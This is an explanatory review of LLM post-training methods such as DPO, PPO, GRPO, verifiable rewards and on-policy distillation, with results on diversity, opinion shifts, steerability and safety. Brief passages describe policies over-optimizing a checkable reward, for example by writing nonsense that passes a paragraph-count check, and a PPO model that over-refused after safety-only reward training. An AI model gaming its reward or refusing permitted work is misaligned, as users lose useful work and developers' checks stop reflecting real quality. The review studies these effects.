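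Another test, in which the team flipped labels at random, suggests why. The DPO policy memorized the labels, while the reward model couldn't do better than guessing. The two shared a network, but the reward model computes its score with a single small final layer, whereas DPO adds up a log-ratio for every token. A less flexible score is harder to fit to noise, which supports the idea that simple judges are easier to learn.

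Their method, DP3O, uses the reward model to soften the labels. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability p of winning, DPO's target changes from 1 to

α + (1 − α) × p

With α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.73. The policy generates no new answers during training.

The gold model compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's and with the dataset's chosen answers. The table gives the average of the two win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

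| Method | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (correct labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but with correct labels it closed only about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The rest presumably comes from iterative DPO's use of fresh answers. With noisy labels, DP3O did better than iterative DPO, which treats a bad reward model's choices as certain and builds each round on the last. On larger models trained on UltraFeedback, DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller, at 1 to 2.5 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.

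### Better comparisons for offline training

Another way to improve DPO is to improve the dataset, which other teams can then reuse. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to examine five open datasets. In four of them, its ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatched labels are probably wrong, but the reward model also makes mistakes, and many of the pairs are nearly ties.

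The team first kept pairs with clear prompts and a chosen answer that the reward model also preferred and scored fairly highly. With Llama 3.1 8B, this mixture of 170,000 pairs barely beat the best existing dataset, TuluDPO, and did worse on coding and instruction following. The filters had removed too many useful examples of some tasks. Adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly math and code, produced UltraMix, which is still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. All eight models tested scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO on an average of 14 benchmarks.

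Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing the first mixture's benchmark scores and reported the final scores on the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may be specific to those tests. Because a reward model selected the pairs, the result also doesn't show how well offline data works without one.

Filtering noise out of preference data can also remove a behavior from the model. When Xu and colleagues dropped safety comparisons in which both answers were unsafe, DPO's answers became safer and more helpful. When they also dropped pairs in which both were safe, the share of safe answers rose from 81% to 96%, but helpfulness fell sharply. The same filter also hurt PPO: the trained model often refused to answer because its reward model had learned only about safety.

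Hu and colleagues add that most evidence against offline training comes from tests of DPO and closely related losses, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap with online training. One version of their EXPO loss can use prompts without labeled answers, which removes one of PPO's advantages. They haven't shown that EXPO matches a well-tuned online method.

### Memory and samples

Offline training still requires the least compute. The table shows how many full-sized networks are held in memory while the policy trains, and how many new answers are needed for one pass through 10,000 prompts.

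| Method | Networks in memory | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference model | 0 |
| DP3O | Policy, reference model | 0 |
| Iterative DPO | Policy, reference model | At least 20,000 |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | At least 20,000 |
| GRPO, eight answers per prompt | Policy, reference model, reward model | 80,000 |
| PPO, one answer per prompt | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | 10,000 |

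The offline methods need only the policy if the reference probabilities are precomputed. DP3O and iterative DPO also need a reward model, but they can run it before training or between rounds. A test suite or answer checker can replace the reward model in any of these methods.

Sampling takes more time than the counts suggest, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one in parallel. DPO's loop may also need more computation than they suggest, since choosing the best and worst of eight answers takes as many samples as GRPO does. The update uses only two of those answers, however, so it needs less memory.

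Offline training is also easier to tune. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, but DPO's only from 0.611 to 0.597. PPO still scored higher at both settings.

Semi-online training saves time in another way. When the model that writes the answers changes only after every 100 updates by the trainer, it can write all the answers for that interval in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, which are slow to sample from, and for agents, whose tasks can take a long time.

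## Measurements of what each stage changes, 2023–2026

Most pipelines change the data and the loss together. If a model's answers become more alike after DPO, the cause may be DPO's loss or comparisons that favored similar answers. To separate the two, a study has to put the same model through different kinds of training while holding either the data or the method fixed. Only a few studies do this, and they often find that the data matter more than one would expect from the method's name.

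### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced models' positions on contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. At regular points in training, each model answered each of 550 questions, covering 11 topics, five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

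In the first stage, the team used the same method to fine-tune each model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca's synthetic examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model got close to that peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged but raised support by 0.15. The models were copying their data, although nobody had built either dataset to teach opinions. Among the relevant examples, 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

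The team then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The table shows how much the average probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

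Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too strong. Several are as large as the shift towards support that they attribute to Alpaca, though all are smaller than WildChat's effect on immigration. The methods also moved the models in different directions. With PPO and SimPO, almost all the probability lost by neutral answers went to support. With DPO, most of it went to opposition on immigration and climate change, while on abortion it was split about evenly between support and opposition.

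They attribute the smaller changes to the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style, tone or length. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so what they share largely cancels out. A dataset with thousands of supportive answers can therefore teach a model very little about whether to be supportive if the rejected answers are supportive too.

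One experiment compared preference-training methods on the same comparisons. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the data, and the opposing answer was always chosen in the other. On immigration, when the supporting answers were chosen, DPO raised the smaller Llama's probability of support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. When the opposing answers were chosen, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

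Preference training can change a model's opinions if the compared responses express different ones, and the method affects how far the model moves. How the methods rank is less certain because it depends on their settings. PPO, for example, moved the model further when the team weakened the KL penalty. The team also reports that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the SFT model, the opposite of what DPO's derivation implies, so their explanation of why DPO stopped partway needs independent confirmation.

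### Variety, and where it goes

Developers had suspected that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this on LLaMA 7B by comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by PPO. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using data from OpenAI's summarization project, and took instruction-following models from an existing project.

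Researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured variety in three ways: how many different word sequences the outputs used, how far apart their meanings were according to a sentence-comparison network, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. On some measures, it also made answers to different prompts more alike.

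However, RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and new kinds of input, as judged by GPT-4, and its advantage tended to be larger when the test differed more from the training data. The new inputs included news articles for the models trained to summarize Reddit posts, and instructions with several dependent steps. But the RLHF models had also been trained on tens of thousands of comparisons that were not used to train the SFT models, so the study compares stages of a pipeline rather than two methods given the same data.

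*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the stage responsible for the loss of diversity depends on the training data. The study compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with checkpoints released after every stage. Both versions went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. SFT for the Think version used 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and was then fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's variety.

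| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Instruct started at Think's 38%, so its own round of SFT raised variety, to 62%. The same loss function had reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another. DPO then lowered variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had little variety left. The study is observational, and Instruct's recovery may partly be a general effect of training a narrowed model on new data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the main point with experiments in which SFT could bring a model's variety closer to that of the target data, whether it started too high or too low.

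The source of the SFT data may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found more variety after SFT than after RLHF. Their summarization model was trained on summaries by thousands of Reddit users with different writing habits, while Olmo's Think model was trained on text generated by two models.

The lost variety was more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a wider range of word sequences than the base model, but its stories were much more alike. A judge model still chose them over the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, so someone reading a single story would probably notice only the improvement.

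Some loss of variety is also desirable, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. On short Python programs only 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there had been in errors.

### A preference for the familiar

Preference data can reduce variety even when the training works perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators favor typical answers over unusual ones of the same quality. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, using only pairs whose answers had the same correctness rating. The answer that a large base model considered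 more probable tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the result was much the same with a second base model.

The effect on training follows from the formula for RLHF's best policy. Suppose that the reward contains, besides the true quality of an answer, a bonus of α times its log probability under the reference model. The best policy then becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × e^(true reward/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

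Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which exaggerates existing differences in the reference model's probabilities. For example, if three jokes are equally good, the one the reference model was most likely to produce becomes even more likely relative to the other two.

| | Reference model | α = β (γ = 2) | α = 4β (γ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
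| Joke C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The policy tells joke A almost every time, even though nobody thinks it is funnier. A better reward model wouldn't help, because it would learn the annotators' bias more accurately. DPO has the same optimal policy, so it would have the same problem.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated an α of about 0.6 from the HelpSteer data. They used the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't be put directly into the formula. The evidence for a bias is good, but it doesn't show how much of the lost variety the bias explains. The bias also can't explain the narrowing of Olmo's Think model during SFT, which involved no comparisons.

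The paper's remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Much of the variety that post-training seems to remove is therefore still in the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they sample. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, and in some cases no temperature setting available to users could have corrected this.

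Karouzos and colleagues concluded that developers can't fix the loss of variety at the time of use alone. They tested switching off the Think model's written reasoning, which lowered accuracy without restoring variety. They did not test asking for several answers at once, so the two findings are compatible.

### Following a view the training did not favor

A narrow default is less of a problem if users can still get something else by asking, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether they can. The team used nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six pairs of opposing values, and the team trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair, making 12 runs per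 setting.

They then tested the models on new questions, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular side. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer for each side it was told to take. In a third test, the model only had to recognize which answer expressed which side. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 runs.

| | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After further training on recognition |
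|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The change in the first row was the purpose of the training, but the other two were side effects. After SFT, the model chose the trained side even when told to choose the other. In most of these failures it also couldn't identify the right answer, so the problem wasn't just a failure to follow the instruction. A small amount of training on the recognition question alone restored both abilities and mostly preserved the model's default choice. That recovery would be surprising if SFT had erased the model's knowledge of the other view. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the similar wording of the two tests may have contributed to it.

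Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate the loss. When the model was told to take the untrained side in answers it wrote itself, a judge model rated how far it did so on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for the requested side, but less firmly.

RLHF and DPO showed the same two effects. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05, so a developer can shift the default and keep most of the steerability. These results can't be used to rank the three methods, because the study ran DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama, with one run per setting.

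The team also simulated annotator disagreement in the RLHF runs by flipping the preferred side on 25% of the training questions. The reward model still favored the majority's side on nearly every question. At the strongest setting, the policy picked that side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. With 45% flipped, it did so 70% of the time. A reward model trained on a three-to-one majority can thus produce a policy that rarely picks the minority's side.

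### New tasks and old abilities

The generalization result from Kirk and colleagues fits a pattern that two other studies popularized in 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues trained models on tasks with explicit rules, including a card game in which the player combines four cards to reach 24. They then changed a rule, such as the value of the face cards. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rule, while SFT made it worse. SFT was still useful as a first step because the model had to produce answers in a usable format before reinforcement learning could reward them.

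*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, examined how much training on a new task damages a model's other abilities, a more general form of InstructGPT's alignment tax. The damage depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused less damage because it usually moved the model less while teaching it the task. It trains on answers the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

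Suppose a question has two correct methods, A and B. The starting model uses A 30% of the time and B 10%, and gets the answer wrong the other 60%. All the human demonstrations happen to use B.

| Policy after training | A | B | Wrong | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Always correct, as close as possible to the start | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
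| Always uses A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

All three policies perform the task perfectly. Reinforcement learning samples A three times as often as B and rewards both, so it ends up somewhere between the second and third rows. SFT ends up at the first row because the demonstrations fully determine its policy.

The difference in this example comes from the data rather than the loss. If the developer sampled the starting model's own answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those, SFT would reach the second row exactly. In a similar test on a small artificial task, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with target answers chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model, and the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The forgetting attributed to SFT therefore comes mostly from training on answers written by others.

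The example also shows why staying close to the starting model doesn't protect variety. The third row is nearer to that model than the first, but both use only one method. In Olmo's Instruct version, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards reduced variety on grade-school math by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to concentration on the most common correct strategy. When the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety on average over all tasks. This is partly because it changed less, as a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

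Results from 2026 also show that reinforcement learning doesn't always generalize better than SFT. In Li's comparison of post-training methods, SFT did about as well as online reinforcement learning on competition math after training on easier problems. This doesn't refute Chu and colleagues, because harder problems in the same subject are a milder test than a changed rule.

Dierking and colleagues' results on forgetting are consistent with these findings. In free writing, their RLHF models followed instructions to take a given side less well than their SFT models, with average scores of 4.3 to 5.5 compared with 5.9. However, their version of RLHF sampled no text. It computed the reward and the KL penalty over the two answer options alone, so the penalty did nothing to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. It also lacked the sampling from the policy that *RL's Razor* credits with reducing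 forgetting.

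## Combined pipelines, 2024–2026

Developers who release a model usually combine several of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in sequence, and some repeat the sequence with answers from the improved model. In the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes 2023 as the year of simple supervised tuning, 2024 as the year DPO dominated open models, and 2025 as the year of long recipes with automatically checked rewards. Developers mostly added new methods to earlier ones rather than replacing them. For example, Olmo 3, from late 2025, still has a DPO stage.

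### Llama 3: six rounds

Meta built its Llama 3 recipe around rejection sampling. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on it with the usual supervised loss. The selection is the same as in best-of-n sampling, but the trained model generates only one answer per user prompt. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier use of the method, in which Meta trained the first versions of the chat model with rejection sampling alone and later versions with rejection sampling followed by PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on its selected answers.

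For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt. If a model writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, 10 samples will include at least one 40% of the time and 30 samples 79% of the time, but the reward model must still score that answer above the others.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, people compared new answers, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Meta used the reward model to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on only the newest comparisons, which kept DPO's data close to what the current model would write. The resulting models generated the answers for the next round.

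Meta's annotators compared two answers from different models and rated how much better the winner was on a four-level scale. They could also edit the winner to produce a third, better answer. Meta discarded pairs in which the winner was only slightly or marginally better. The benefit of this filter isn't obvious, because Stiennon and colleagues had found that dropping low-confidence labels usually made their reward model worse. Meta also added a term to the DPO loss to prevent likelihood displacement.

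Models wrote most of the supervised data. Early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta used simple rules to reduce them. A harder problem was that training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding answers didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse.

Meta checked the solutions in its synthetic coding dialogues by running the code. A parser and unit tests checked each solution, the model received any error messages and tried again, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The process produced roughly a million coding dialogues. Meta used the test results only to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, but a developer can also use them directly as a reward.

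The six rounds built on one another, so it is hard to tell how much any one stage contributed. Tülu 3 has a simpler sequence of stages, and its paper reports scores after each one.

### Tülu 3: a score after every stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, including the data and code. The recipe uses 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 354,192 comparisons for DPO. The last stage is reinforcement learning on a far smaller set of problems with checkable answers.

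The team built the comparisons by collecting answers from its own SFT model and other models and having a language model judge them, much as in UltraFeedback. Tülu 3 therefore combines SFT, AI feedback, DPO and reinforcement learning in one pipeline. The team chose a length-normalized version of DPO because it was simple and took little compute, and did not pursue more compute-intensive experiments with PPO.

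| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, competition math | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, grade-school math | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B model, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B model, average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

(The largest model took a slightly different set of tests, so its average isn't comparable with the others.)

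DPO produced most of the improvement over SFT at every size. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on the skills it rewarded, such as math. On the 405-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the competition math score from 63.4 to 59.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.3. Safety scores fell after DPO at all three sizes.

### Rewards from a check

Lambert and colleagues called their last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer and gives the model a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. For math, the program compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs tests. For an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs.

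Lambert describes such a reward as exact, unlike a reward model's estimate of what people prefer. The check itself is exact, but it may cover only part of what the developer wants. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and three paragraphs of nonsense satisfy the instruction above. Policies can therefore still over-optimize a verifiable reward, even when there is no reward model whose mistakes they could exploit.

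Checked rewards work with PPO, but many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the trainer computes the advantage of each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a math problem and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43.

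| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The trainer assigns each answer's advantage to all of its tokens, then applies PPO's clipped update. This makes the first solution more likely and the other three less likely.

GRPO removes PPO's value network and instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt as the expected result. This saves the memory and computation needed to train a second network, but it requires generating several answers to every prompt. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too.

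*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used PPO with verifiable rewards for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models but switched to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model, which removed the need for a reward model at this stage. Under PPO, the reward model had presumably served as a starting point for the value network, as it did in InstructGPT.

### DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning had already brought steady gains in OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. Lambert points out that o1's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the compute used for this training, so each doubling of compute brought a similar gain. Accuracy rose in the same way with the compute used for each answer. OpenAI did not release the model's weights or a recipe that others could follow.

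DeepSeek released R1, with open weights and a paper, in January 2025. Its researchers had also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. R1-Zero learned to write long chains of reasoning because answers reached that way were correct more often, and its accuracy kept rising as training continued. Lambert credits Tülu 3 with naming verifiable rewards and R1 with making them popular.

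The other training stages remained useful after R1-Zero, whose output was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a later round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Olmo 3: learning from the difference between two models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied all three of Tülu 3's stages to a model that reasons before it answers. It used about 2.25 million examples for SFT, 200,000 comparisons for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

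For each prompt in their comparisons, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one, with no judge ranking them. The team called this delta learning because the training signal comes from the gap in quality between the two answers. The method relied on the larger model's answer usually being better, and no one checked this for individual pairs.

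The team compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen answers alone.

| Model | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT (development version) | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

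Training Olmo to imitate the chosen answers lowered its score on every benchmark, even though a much stronger model had written them. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the answers were weaker than the examples Olmo had already been trained on.

DPO can improve a model with answers that are no longer worth imitating. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Olmo checks its arithmetic in 80% of its solutions, the larger Qwen model in 70% and the smaller one in 20%. Imitating the larger model would lower Olmo's rate towards 70%. But DPO would push Olmo to check more often than it already does, because checking is much more common in the larger model's chosen answers than in the smaller model's rejected ones.

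Neither answer came from the model in training, so these pairs are entirely off-policy. Online DPO did much better than offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, but the Olmo result shows that off-policy pairs can still be useful when the difference between the answers is large and relevant. Training on these pairs for too long hurt performance, and the team tuned the dataset size.

They also tested whether DPO was needed before reinforcement learning. On ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The combined gain of 4.0 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 2.6 and 1.8, so the model seems to have learned mostly different things from the two stages. Each result comes from a single run, and the reinforcement learning lasted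 only 1,000 steps.

DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition math problem would succeed. If training had only made the model choose its existing correct solutions more often, its success rate over many attempts would have changed little. This result is relevant to whether more reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out those the base model already has, a question Lambert leaves open.

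### Changes to GRPO, and their cost

Among other changes to GRPO, Ettinger and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always failed or nearly always solved. With the division, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one among 16, and 1.0 if eight of the 16 are correct. Without it, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the rare success counts about twice as much as the common one instead of about four times as much.

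When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The team dropped these groups of answers and kept sampling until the batch was full. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also removed problems in advance if the starting model solved them in more than five of eight attempts.

They also dropped the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model, and reported that this caused no over-optimization or instability. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that checks a final answer is equally reliable however far training moves the policy, but this argument doesn't apply to rewards from a judge model.

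The stage took a lot of computing, mainly because the model had to generate long answers. They averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, generating them took about five times as much computing as the training updates. After the first release, the team continued the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning with four different learning rates had taken about 37,000 GPU-hours.

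### What checks leave to preferences

The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model show how much the extra reinforcement learning improved it. The last column gives scores for the extended run, released as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
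| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning almost doubled the score for following checkable instructions, which DPO had slightly lowered. But DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points, and the long reinforcement learning run erased that gain. Olmo's Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace, followed a similar pattern. At 32 billion parameters, its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with reinforcement learning.

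The team had tried to prevent this by mixing in general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts for the Think models. A judge model scored these answers from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer. In a test at 7 billion parameters, training only on checkable instructions raised the instruction-following score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, while the mixture kept both high. The mixed run earned lower reward within each domain but did as well or better on outside tests, which suggests that the judge's scores reduced over-optimization. Some over-optimization still occurred in the longest run.

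Verifiable rewards have not removed the need for judgments of quality. No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or a story is worth reading, so developers who want to improve such writing have to use comparisons, a judge's scores or a rubric. Tone also requires such judgments, although filtering demonstrations can fix the crudest faults, as with Meta's rules against emojis and apologies.

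A program or a judge can detect that a model refused, but deciding whether it should have refused a borderline request takes judgment. The training stage alone doesn't predict the effect on safety. Tülu 3's safety scores fell after DPO, while Olmo's rose most during extended reinforcement learning, although safety was not one of the four domains in that stage's training mixture.

### On-policy distillation

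Verifiable rewards give one score to an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation gives a target for every token, as supervised fine-tuning does, but on the model's own text. The model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes its probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

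Suppose a student begins a sentence with "The capital of Australia is" and then writes "Sydney". At that position, the two models have these probabilities:

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The KL divergence from the teacher, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.60 × ln(12) + 0.30 × ln(0.333) + 0.10 × ln(2), or 1.23. At the earlier words, where the models agree, it would be close to zero. The loss therefore identifies the token where the student went wrong, which a single reward for the whole sentence could not do. The teacher also predicts the next words after the mistake, so the student can learn how to correct itself after writing "Sydney".

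*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on Meta's small open-weight model for personal devices, places this stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The supervised stage uses human and synthetic data, making about one pass through each dataset to keep some variety in the model's answers. The final stage combines reward models, automatic checks and signals of task success. Other developers use distillation to combine skills, as in Ma, Wei and colleagues' MOPD (2026), where one student learns different abilities from several teachers.

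The method requires a teacher that is better than the student, at least at the skill being taught, so it has the same limit as imitating GPT-4. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) disputes the need for fresh answers, arguing that distillation on answers the student wrote beforehand is often better. This would also avoid generating new answers throughout training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines how the method can fail as well as help.

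### What developers disclose

The open recipes state their stages and who or what judged the answers.

| Model | Stages | Source of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT with rejection sampling, then DPO, in six rounds | People, and a reward model trained on their choices |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | A judge model for DPO, then automatic checks |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | The relative strength of two models for DPO, then checks and a judge model |
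| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | SFT, on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning | A teacher model, then reward models and checks |

Such detail is unusual for leading models. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models in Chatbot Arena's public ranking had released its post-training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed parts of their methods. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update and of deliberative alignment, OpenAI confirms that it uses users' ratings, judge models, SFT and reinforcement learning. Anthropic confirms that it uses AI feedback based on its constitution.

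In these statements, neither company says whether it uses DPO, PPO or GRPO for its current models, or how many human comparisons it still collects. Inferring those details from the open recipes would be guesswork. Lambert says that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, and that work on human preferences continues but develops more slowly and attracts less attention than before. This is an informed view of the field rather than a company disclosure. Because "RLHF" can now include AI feedback, the term's use in a report, including the one on Muse Glimmer, doesn't show that people made the comparisons.
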